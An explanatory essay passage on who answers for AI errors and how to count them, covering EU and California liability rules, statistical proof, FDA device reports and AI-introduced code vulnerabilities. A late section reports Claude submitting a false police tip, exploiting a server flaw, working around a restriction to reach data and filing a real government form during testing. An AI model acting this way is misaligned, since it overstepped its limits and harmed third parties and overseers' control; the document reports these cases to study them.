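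The broad form of the order lasted less than five months. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume its normal deletion for conversations after 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then fought over how much of this material the publishers could see. OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over the relevant ones, arguing that nearly all the rest had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The publishers had reason to insist on the whole sample, because OpenAI's choice of search terms would have determined which failures they could find.

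The privacy objection was strong because the publishers wanted to measure a pattern across millions of strangers' conversations. Tracing one error requires far fewer records. The client in the care case needs only the log of one summary about her from a known day in March, and preserving it exposes hardly anyone else. But if the log has no identifier linking it to her file, a court might have to choose between letting the entry be deleted and ordering the provider to keep everyone's logs.

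In both lawsuits, the company with the most to lose from the useful record held the main copy. The Tesla plaintiffs could check the company's account because a second copy had survived in the wreck. ChatGPT's users may have copies of their own conversations, but only OpenAI had the full logs, so the publishers needed a court order to get them. Most people harmed by an AI-drafted document are in the publishers' position, but with far less money for lawyers. The council could improve their chances of getting the record, at little expense, by saving its own copy of each first draft on the day the tool produces it.

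## Deciding who answers when the records are missing

Many people harmed by an AI error will never see a first draft or a log, but somebody may still have to compensate them. Courts have faced a similar problem before. In 1944, after a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in a waitress's hand, a California judge argued that the bottler should pay even if nobody had been careless. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) places that opinion in a long tradition of putting liability on whoever can best manage a risk. Strict liability grew out of such arguments, and under it the waitress wouldn't need to know what had gone wrong in the bottling plant.

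The same reasoning is a strong argument against requiring a trace. The client who lost her home help is just as hungry whether the tool or the clerk invented her daughter. The provider designed the tool and the council decided how carefully staff should check it, so both could have reduced the risk, and she could not. They also control the records, so if she could win only by producing a trace, both would be safer keeping no records.

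There are four main ways to decide who answers for an error without tracing its source: hold the signer or deployer responsible, presume the missing facts, treat the person's and the AI's contributions alike, or rely on statistics.

### The signer or deployer answers for everything

The simplest rule is that whoever signs or uses the work answers for all of it, as Axon says of police officers. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. The passenger didn't need the chatbot's log, but he had a screenshot of its answer.

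California enacted part of this rule in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

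A Senate amendment in September 2025 clarified that AB 316 leaves the other defences in place (California Legislature, 2025). If the council in the social care case were a Californian county, it could still make three of the four arguments below.

| The county's argument | Allowed under AB 316? | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool acted on its own | No | None needed |
| The panel would have ended her home help anyway | Yes | The panel's papers and minutes |
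| Nobody could have foreseen an invented relative | Yes | Test results and earlier complaints |
| The provider was at fault | Yes | The first draft, the log and the contract |

A law firm writing on Mondaq stresses that AB 316 does not create strict liability, and calls the argument the statute removes "always legally questionable". The statute therefore probably changes few verdicts. The firm expects documentation to matter more, because the remaining defences depend on it.

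If the signer is held responsible, the client doesn't have to answer two of the four questions. She can sue the county over a false sentence in its file without knowing that AI was involved or who wrote the sentence. But she still has to prove that the sentence caused her to lose the meals.

### Presuming what the claimant cannot prove

A presumption is a legal rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains several that could help someone without a log. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

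In the EU example, the town's provider starts selling its tool in January 2028. The tool's output includes a daughter the client does not have, the panel ends the client's home help, and the client becomes ill from missed meals. Her claim against the provider would go as follows.

1. She files a lawsuit and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. These might include the summary, proof that she has no daughter, her medical records and evidence that the town used the tool.
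2. At her request, the court orders the provider to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can make the provider present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the provider doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It does the same if she shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
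4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
5. If she has gone through disclosure and proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. She must first show that what she wants presumed is likely.
6. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

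A provider that withholds its log therefore loses only the argument about the defect. It could still dispute causation by saying that the clerk wrote the sentence about the daughter. The presumption in step 4 may not help the claimant much either. An overdose is typical of a defect in software that calculates doses, but a court might not think malnutrition is typical of a defect in software that summarises conversations.

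Deleted logs leave the bigger gap. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but in the 2028 example the provider had lawfully deleted the log three months before the client complained. The provider would have nothing to withhold, so the presumption in step 3 would probably not arise. The missing log might help the client show that proof is excessively difficult, but she would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

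Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that the Directive doesn't define "plausibility", "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". National courts will have to decide, for example, whether inventing a relative is an obvious malfunction. Sweden's draft law treats the presumptions as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. Jones Day doubts that the EU intended this.

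### Which products and harms the Directive covers

The Directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet applied its presumptions. Older tools remain under the old rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain harms: death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of non-professional data. The client's malnutrition would count. A rejected job applicant, a borrower refused a loan or a company that lost money on a faulty report would generally have no claim. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a language model's bad career tip as an example of what the rules don't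 cover. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), AI systems are products, even if a company supplies them as a cloud service, but information such as media content is not. The drafting tool is therefore a product under the Directive, but the report it drafts probably is not.

It also applies to the provider rather than the deployer, so the town would be liable under it only if the town had in effect become the manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the tool. Otherwise, the client's claim against the town depends on national law, which usually requires her to prove carelessness.

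In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order deployers of high-risk AI systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence. Courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

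### How countries are putting it into law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two countries that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started and 13 that had reported no significant progress. Germany should now count as finished too, since it published its Act on 27 October. Sweden's rules would start three weeks late, on 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland says it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country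 has put it into law, so people in late countries may have to rely on the old rules until then.

The rules will also vary by country. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there needs to show only that proof is difficult.

Germany's disclosure rules go further than the Directive's. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from the defendant and from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. If the town in the example were German, the client could sue the provider and ask the court to order the town to produce the first draft. If the town refused, the court could consider penalties, but it would not presume that the tool was defective. That is fair to the provider, which can't make the town cooperate, but it leaves the client without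 her best evidence.

She would also have to sue before a German court could order any of this. At a parliamentary hearing in April, Felix Methmann of the German consumer federation asked for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He expected the threat of a court order to persuade companies to show their evidence early, if only to deter hopeless claims. That may be true of a company whose log clears it. But Methmann has the better argument when the company will delete the log after six months, because an injured person may need most of that time to find a lawyer.

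None of this helps a council's client in England. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform there, is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

### Treating the person's and the AI's contributions alike

Presumptions rest on the idea that better records could have established the facts. Mukherjee and Chang argue that in some work no record could separate the person's contribution from the AI's. They attribute this to "fluid agency", their term for AI behaviour that is partly random, responds to earlier exchanges and adapts to the user.

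In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a scholar sets a topic, and an AI research agent chooses the sources and how to analyse them. The scholar praises some results, the agent produces more like them, and its findings change what the scholar asks next. When an important idea appears, it could be the agent's extrapolation from the scholar's preferences or the scholar's reaction to the agent's earlier output. They think that even a perfect log of every message couldn't show where the idea began.

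They then argue that this breaks the usual ways of assigning liability. If the user closely controls the output, as when someone has a chatbot draft a contract, courts will probably hold the user responsible for errors. If the system has a narrow purpose, such as diagnosis, its developer can foresee the risks and reasonably be held responsible for them. When an adaptive agent has a broad task, the user has less control and the developer can foresee less. Any rule that depends on separating the contributions will then fail, or will require a court to decide first whether they can be separated, which may be as hard as separating them.

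Mukherjee and Chang propose functional equivalence, which means that if reasonable record-keeping can't establish where something came from, the law should treat human and AI contributions alike when it assigns rights and responsibilities. They offer this as a practical default and don't claim that people and machines are morally equal. For harms in dangerous fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy AI, with a reduction for those that can show careful testing and monitoring. For common, less serious harms, they suggest no-fault funds like the American programme for vaccine injuries.

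The argument is convincing for recommendations and ideas, but much weaker for factual errors like the invented daughter, because the first draft usually shows whether the tool or the clerk introduced them. Functional equivalence also depends on records, since it applies only after reasonable record-keeping has failed, and an organisation that wants the reduction needs evidence of its testing and monitoring. Even a no-fault fund would need proof that AI was involved, just as someone who claims for a vaccine injury must show that they had the vaccine.

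*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a follow-up, returns to tracing and proposes that courts examine how an AI system operated and treat the findings as indirect evidence about the people behind it. The goals the system pursued would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A graph of the interactions would help a court divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful and general, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Working out what either should have foreseen would take detailed records of what the agents did, so the proposal is an argument for better logs.

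### Statistical proof

A claimant without a log may be able to compare how often errors occur with the tool and without it. Let $R$ be the error rate with AI divided by the rate without. The probability that AI caused a particular error is then

$$\text{probability of causation} = \frac{R-1}{R}$$

In a hypothetical example, people working alone make a certain error in 4% of documents. One tool raises the rate to 6% and another to 10%.

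| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 documents | 60 | 100 |
| Errors added by the tool | 20 | 60 |
| $R$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 60% |
| Errors compensated if proof must exceed 50% | 0 | 100 |

In English and American civil courts, a claimant usually has to show that the tool more likely than not caused the error, meaning a probability above 50%. This requires $R$ to be greater than 2. If the claimants had no other evidence, everyone who suffered an error with the first tool would lose, although it added 20 errors. Everyone who suffered one with the second would win, although 40 of them would have suffered it anyway. Paying each claimant in proportion to the probability would make the total compensation correct, but courts rarely do this. Many courts in continental Europe expect stronger proof than 50%, so even the second group might lose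 there.

The formula also assumes that the tool never prevents an error. The first tool might have prevented all 40 human errors and introduced 60 of its own. The rates would be the same, but the tool would have caused every remaining error. If the two sets of documents are otherwise comparable, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

A claimant can make a stronger case by comparing rates for a narrower kind of error, such as inventing a relative. If people writing up home visits by hand did this once in 5,000 summaries and the tool did it once in 100, $R$ would be 50 and the probability of causation would be 98%.

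Statistics can also show that a claim is weak even when nobody disputes where the error came from. The client had a 90% chance of losing her home help with the false sentence and a 60% chance without it, so the formula gives a 33% probability that the sentence caused the loss. Even if a perfect log proved that the tool invented the daughter, the client would not have shown that the sentence probably caused her to lose the help.

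Mukherjee and Chang note that American courts already accept statistical evidence when they apportion antitrust damages or look for employment discrimination. Those cases usually concern patterns across many transactions or people, and a judge may want more than a rate before blaming a tool for one sentence. Calculating a rate also requires a record of which documents involved AI.

### What goes wrong when nobody traces the error

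If whoever signs the work is responsible for it, the blame can fall on the last person who handled it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Mukherjee and Chang cite a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. These cases show that prosecutors can charge the driver more easily than the company, but not that either driver was blameless, since both were supposed to be watching the road.

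The clerk in the care case is in a similar position. The council would normally pay for the clerk's mistake, but the clerk could still lose their job over an ordinary-looking sentence that the tool invented. The Product Liability Directive offers some protection against shifting the cost this way. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so the provider couldn't pay the client less by arguing that the clerk should have noticed the error.

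Compensating the client also doesn't fix the tool. If the council settles and never looks for the source of the sentence, the provider has no reason to think anything is wrong. Strict liability gives a provider a financial motive to investigate, but the provider can't investigate without knowing what the tool received and produced.

The provider and the deployer must still divide the compensation between them. Under the Directive, the client can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. In California, a defendant can point to the fault of anyone else involved. Contracts can fix the shares in advance, but if they don't, the companies will need the log to work out their shares, even though the client didn't need it to recover. The client is still better off, because the companies can better afford the dispute and can have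 it after she has been paid.

Presumptions don't help a client who doesn't suspect AI, because she can't sue a provider she doesn't know exists. Under Article 16 of the Directive, her three years to sue start only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But there is a final cut-off, normally ten years after the product went on the market, whether or not she has found out.

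### Do presumptions give firms a reason to keep logs?

Matheson advises companies to review what they keep because of the new disclosure rules. Whether keeping logs pays depends on how a provider expects to fare without them. Let $q$ be the share of disputes in which a log would show that its tool was at fault, $p$ the share that it would lose without a log, $L$ the average payout and $c$ the cost of logging per dispute. If courts follow the log whenever there is one, keeping it saves the provider money when

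$$(p-q)L > c$$

Suppose the tool is at fault in 30% of disputes and the average payout is €40,000. With logs, the provider pays an average of €12,000 per dispute. If claimants must prove everything themselves and win 10% of cases without logs, the provider pays an average of €4,000 and is better off deleting the logs. If presumptions let claimants win 60% of cases without logs, the provider pays an average of €24,000, so it benefits from keeping logs as long as they cost less than €12,000 per dispute.

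So presumptions can make logging worthwhile only if they apply when the log is missing. The Directive's clearest presumption applies when a company fails to disclose evidence it has, so it does little to discourage companies from deleting logs on a lawful schedule.

The EU's AI Act will narrow this gap from December 2027, when its first logging duties start. Under the preamble to the Product Liability Directive, a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation breaks a safety rule, which would let a court presume the product is defective. But a tool that logs everything and erases the logs after six months would comply. Lawmakers could give providers a reason to keep logs longer by extending the presumption to any case where a log was deleted while the document it explains was still in use.

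## Counting AI errors across many cases

Presumptions can help a court decide one claim without a log, but they don't help a regulator, hospital or researcher find out whether a tool makes errors more common. To find that out, they need to know how many errors the AI caused, how many times people used it, and how often the same errors happen without it.

Suppose a council discovers that its drafting tool put invented relatives into 30 summaries last year. That is one summary in 100 if staff used the tool for 3,000 visits, but one in 10,000 if they used it for 300,000, and clerks who write up visits by hand might do no better than that. Public counts of AI errors usually give only the number of errors, which is itself uncertain, and not how often the tool was used.

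### Medical device reports

MAUDE, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) counted how many of 429 reports about AI-enabled devices concerned the AI.

| Was the problem related to AI? | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
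| Possibly | 108 | 25% |
| Unlikely | 173 | 40% |
| Not enough information to tell | 148 | 34% |

If none of the 148 unclear reports involved an AI problem, the share of possibly AI-related reports is 25%. If all of them did, it is 60%. In general, if $k$ of $n$ reports are possibly AI-related and $m$ are unclear, then

$$\frac{k}{n} \le \text{true share} \le \frac{k+m}{n}$$

The two bounds differ by $m/n$, which is about 34 percentage points here. Collecting twice as many reports of the same quality would not narrow this gap.

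Leaving out the unclear reports gives 108 out of 281, or 38%, but this assumes that the unclear reports resemble the others. Most of them may have nothing to do with AI, if people mention software when it obviously fails. Or many of them may involve AI, if people don't realise that it missed something. The 25% figure is also not a minimum for harm that AI caused, because a "possibly" related report doesn't establish causation.

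A regulator could narrow the range without investigating every unclear report. Suppose the FDA picked 50 of the 148 unclear reports at random, obtained the manufacturers' logs and found that 20 were possibly AI-related. The best estimate would then be that 39% of all 429 reports were possibly AI-related, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This would work only if the manufacturers had kept the logs for those 50 cases.

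Drug regulators have long dealt with reports of reactions that a drug is only suspected of causing. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, explain that assessors grade the link between a drug and a reaction from "certain" to "unlikely", with separate grades for cases that need more data or cannot be assessed. One test is to stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away, or to give it again and see whether the reaction returns. The equivalent for AI is to try to reproduce the error and then remove or replace parts of the system. Balendran and colleagues want each report to include the software version, the other systems involved and the events leading up to the error. They also warn that automatic logs often lack clinical context, so both the hospital's account and the manufacturer's log are necessary.

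Newer counts cover more reports but don't resolve the uncertainty. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 devices, only 5.2% of those examined. The rest may be safe, hospitals may rarely use them, or their errors may have gone unrecognised. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* raises the last possibility when it questions how well MAUDE captures problems specific to AI.

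In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports since 2021 about devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. A doctor can report a missed abnormality without mentioning software, so the fact that this share is far below 25% doesn't suggest that the devices have improved.

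The same investigation shows how much a manufacturer's records can change a count. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It said that some of the others came from data display problems, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Anyone counting these errors must therefore either include all 16 or trust the company's figure of one.

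Recalls are better evidence that a device had a fault, because a company has had to remove or correct it, but they don't necessarily show that the AI was at fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices and found that problems related to use were the most common reason for recalls. If a doctor misreads a confusing AI display, one reviewer might count an AI error and another a human error, so any count needs a rule for such cases.

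### The TruDi surgical system

The Reuters investigation includes figures on the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. The system had been on the market for about three years when its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the device now used AI. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Nobody has confirmed the reports, most of which allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head.

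Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said no credible evidence connected the system or its AI to any alleged injury.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports, which the FDA warns often lack detail, can't establish blame on their own and sometimes describe the same incident twice. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation hardly changed. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once the device had AI. Still, a ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, and the lack of evidence of causation doesn't show that the AI was safe.

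AI errors are hard to count partly because it is hard to separate the AI from the rest of the device. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Tracking the instruments is a different task, which a navigation system presumably also had to perform before 2021. To tell whether the AI contributed to an injury, an investigator would need to know which features were on, what the screen showed and where the instrument really was.

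Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegation and says it only distributed the system. The lawsuits may reveal some of this information, but people monitoring AI errors may not get to see it. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Reuters could not review those records because a court order protects them.

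### Tracing vulnerabilities in software

Software developers have a record that hospitals lack. Their version-control programs store every set of code changes, called a commit, with its author and date. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, whose name refers to "vibe coding" (having an AI write software with little human review), uses this history to count security vulnerabilities that AI introduced. It describes its method as starting from the fix for a vulnerability and working backwards through the commits.

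1. Collect published security advisories and find the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. Identify the code that the fix changed, then search the history for the commit that introduced it.
3. Check that earlier commit for an AI signature, such as a coding tool named as co-author, a bot's email address or a marker in the commit message.
4. Have a language model study the fix to understand the vulnerability, then judge whether the signed commit actually caused it.

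One case involves OpenClaw, a program whose developers relied heavily on AI. Its list of approved chat users accepted display names, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved user's ID. The Radar links this mistake to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The last step matters because an AI may have edited the same file without causing the problem. Even with this step, the history can point to the wrong commit, and the model can get a borderline case wrong. Omissions are also harder to trace. If a programmer left out a necessary security check, the fix adds new lines and may not change any old line that the Radar could trace to an earlier commit.

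By 20 March 2026, the Radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories. Four days later, it had confirmed 78 among 46,831, or 0.17%. However, it could trace only the 24% of those advisories for which it had a fix. Among those roughly 11,200 advisories, the share was 0.7%.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, says the count is a lower bound. He estimates that the true number is five to ten times as large, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, where only about 20 of more than 300 advisories had clear AI signals because its developers had removed most of the AI signatures. If AI caused all 300, the Radar would be finding one in 15. Projects that keep the signatures would need a much smaller correction, so the estimate depends on how many projects remove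 them as OpenClaw did.

Zhao also argues that the low count can't mean AI code is safer. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be "orders of magnitude" safer than human code. He is probably right that the Radar misses many cases, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. AI's share of advisories with a known fix is about a sixth of Claude Code's share of commits. Many vulnerabilities also stay hidden for years, so some of these advisories concern code people wrote before the tool existed.

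### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Of the 35 cases the Radar found in March, 27 involved Claude Code and 4 involved GitHub Copilot. In Infosecurity's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao said that Claude Code leads mostly because it always leaves a signature, while the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace. Claude Code's popularity also raises its count.

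If a tool produces $N$ commits, introduces $r$ vulnerabilities per commit and signs a share $s$ of its work, a tracker that relies on signatures will find about

$$C = N \times r \times s$$

A tool can have a low error count because few people use it, because the code it writes is safe, or because it rarely signs that code. In a hypothetical comparison of two tools, the second is twice as dangerous as the first.

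| | Always signs | Signs 10% of commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 100 | 200 |
| Vulnerabilities the tracker finds | 100 | 20 |
| Signed commits | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Found per 1,000 signed commits | 1 | 2 |

The raw count makes the more dangerous tool look five times safer. Dividing that count by the number of signed commits corrects this, provided that signed and unsigned work are equally likely to contain vulnerabilities. They may not be if developers remove signatures mainly from hurried projects.

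Publishing raw counts by tool also gives companies a reason to stop signing AI code, just as a judge's suspicion of labelled police reports gives officers a reason to omit the label. Zhao's team is working on models that would recognise AI code by its style, without a signature. These models would have to search harmless code as well as vulnerable code. Otherwise they would find more AI errors without showing how much AI code there was overall.

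*SWE-chat* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison because it records how much code people and AI agents each wrote. The researchers ran an automatic security checker on the code before and after each commit and counted the new warnings.

| How the code was written | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |
| Person and AI together | 0.15 |
| Person alone | 0.12 |

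The vibe-coding rate is nearly four times the human rate. If the commits were otherwise alike, the probability of causation for a vulnerability in vibe-coded work would be about 74%. They probably weren't, because developers choose when to let an agent take over, and may do so more often for quick prototypes than for carefully maintained software. Some of the checker's warnings may also be false alarms, because it looks for suspicious patterns.

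### A false tip that the recipient could not trace

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to have seen somebody fitting the suspect's description near a street mentioned on the site, but the site did not describe the suspect. The form did not require a name or contact details, and the model gave none.

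The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police found the submission in their records only after Anthropic told them, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. Until then, they had the text but nothing to suggest that an AI had written it.

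Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic had a transcript of what Claude did, and concluded from it that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police could not have learned this from the tip. They also had to wait for Anthropic to review the transcript, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

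The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or was accidentally closed by the model. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

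Finding such cases is difficult even with the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for occasions when Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across those while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

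Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The false tip is consistent with that result, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious. But a search for serious break-ins can't show how common smaller errors are.

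The October review describes the cases it found, but Search Engine Journal points out that it doesn't measure how often agents do such things elsewhere. Anthropic could estimate a rate by having people review a random sample of transcripts, including ones its scans did not flag. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never searches them.

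### The EU's duty to investigate serious incidents

Anthropic published its review voluntarily, but Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

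A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

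The client's malnutrition in the social care case could qualify as serious harm to health, but somebody would first have to connect it with the tool. Her doctor may know only that she missed meals, and the panel only that the file mentioned a daughter. The provider will not report or investigate the harm if nobody tells it. If the town tells the provider after both have deleted the log, the provider may argue that a link to the tool is not reasonably likely.

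Article 73 will probably miss many of the harms that AI contributes to, and MAUDE contains many reports of harm that AI had no part in. A difference between the two totals would therefore reflect the reporting rules more than the safety of the systems. The comparison is even harder for AI in medical devices, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for those products, and separate medical-device rules cover injuries.

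Neither system would count the invented relatives that clerks noticed and removed, although those are the best warning of the ones they miss. Article 73 also doesn't require providers to report how often people use a system, so the reports wouldn't show whether a tool had more serious incidents because it was more dangerous or because more people used it. A provider could also argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, the same argument a bank could make about the right to an explanation.

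### Measuring added errors without tracing any of them

A monitor can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who gets the AI first. Suppose a council with 40 social work teams draws lots to choose 20 that get the drafting tool in January, and the other 20 get it in July. In June, reviewers check 2,000 summaries from each group against recordings of the visits, without knowing which teams had the tool. They find errors in 120 summaries from the teams with the tool and 80 from the teams without it.

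The error rates are 6% and 4%, so access to the tool added about 20 errors per 1,000 summaries. With samples this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33, and the range would be wider if some teams are more careful than others. The council doesn't need to know which errors came from the tool, because it drew lots and the groups should otherwise be similar. Comparing them in the same month avoids confusing the tool's effect with a change in staff or workload.

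The TruDi figures lack this comparison. If Acclarent had first added the AI at randomly chosen hospitals and counted operations and injuries everywhere, more frequent use could not have explained a difference in the injury rate. Many organisations already introduce software in stages, so choosing the order at random would take little extra effort. The police reports in the experiment on supervisors came from a randomised trial. Researchers are beginning to pool such evidence, and *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out a plan for reviewing AI errors and patient harms across randomised trials.

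The council still needs to know how many people used AI. Some clerks with the tool will ignore it, and some clerks without it will use a chatbot on their phones. If a share $a$ of summaries in the first group involved AI and a share $b$ in the second, then

$$\text{errors added by using AI} = \frac{\text{difference in error rates}}{a-b}$$

If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 30%, the difference of 2 percentage points becomes 4 points, or 40 added errors per 1,000 AI-assisted summaries. If the council wrongly assumed that nobody in the waiting group used AI, it would calculate only 25. The formula works only if the chatbots cause errors about as often as the tool does, and if getting the tool affects errors only through its use.

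The tool's log can supply $a$, but it doesn't record clerks' use of chatbots. The council could ask clerks to disclose that use, though many might not. It could also survey them anonymously, since the formula needs only the share of AI-assisted summaries in each group, not the clerks' names. Clerks who would never label a file as AI-assisted may answer such a survey honestly.

Rare harms are a bigger obstacle for trials. If a tool doubled the risk of a serious injury from 1 to 2 in 10,000 cases, a trial would need about 235,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Few hospitals or councils could manage that, so regulators will still need individual reports to discover rare harms. A trial also tests the version in use at the time, which the provider may replace a month later.

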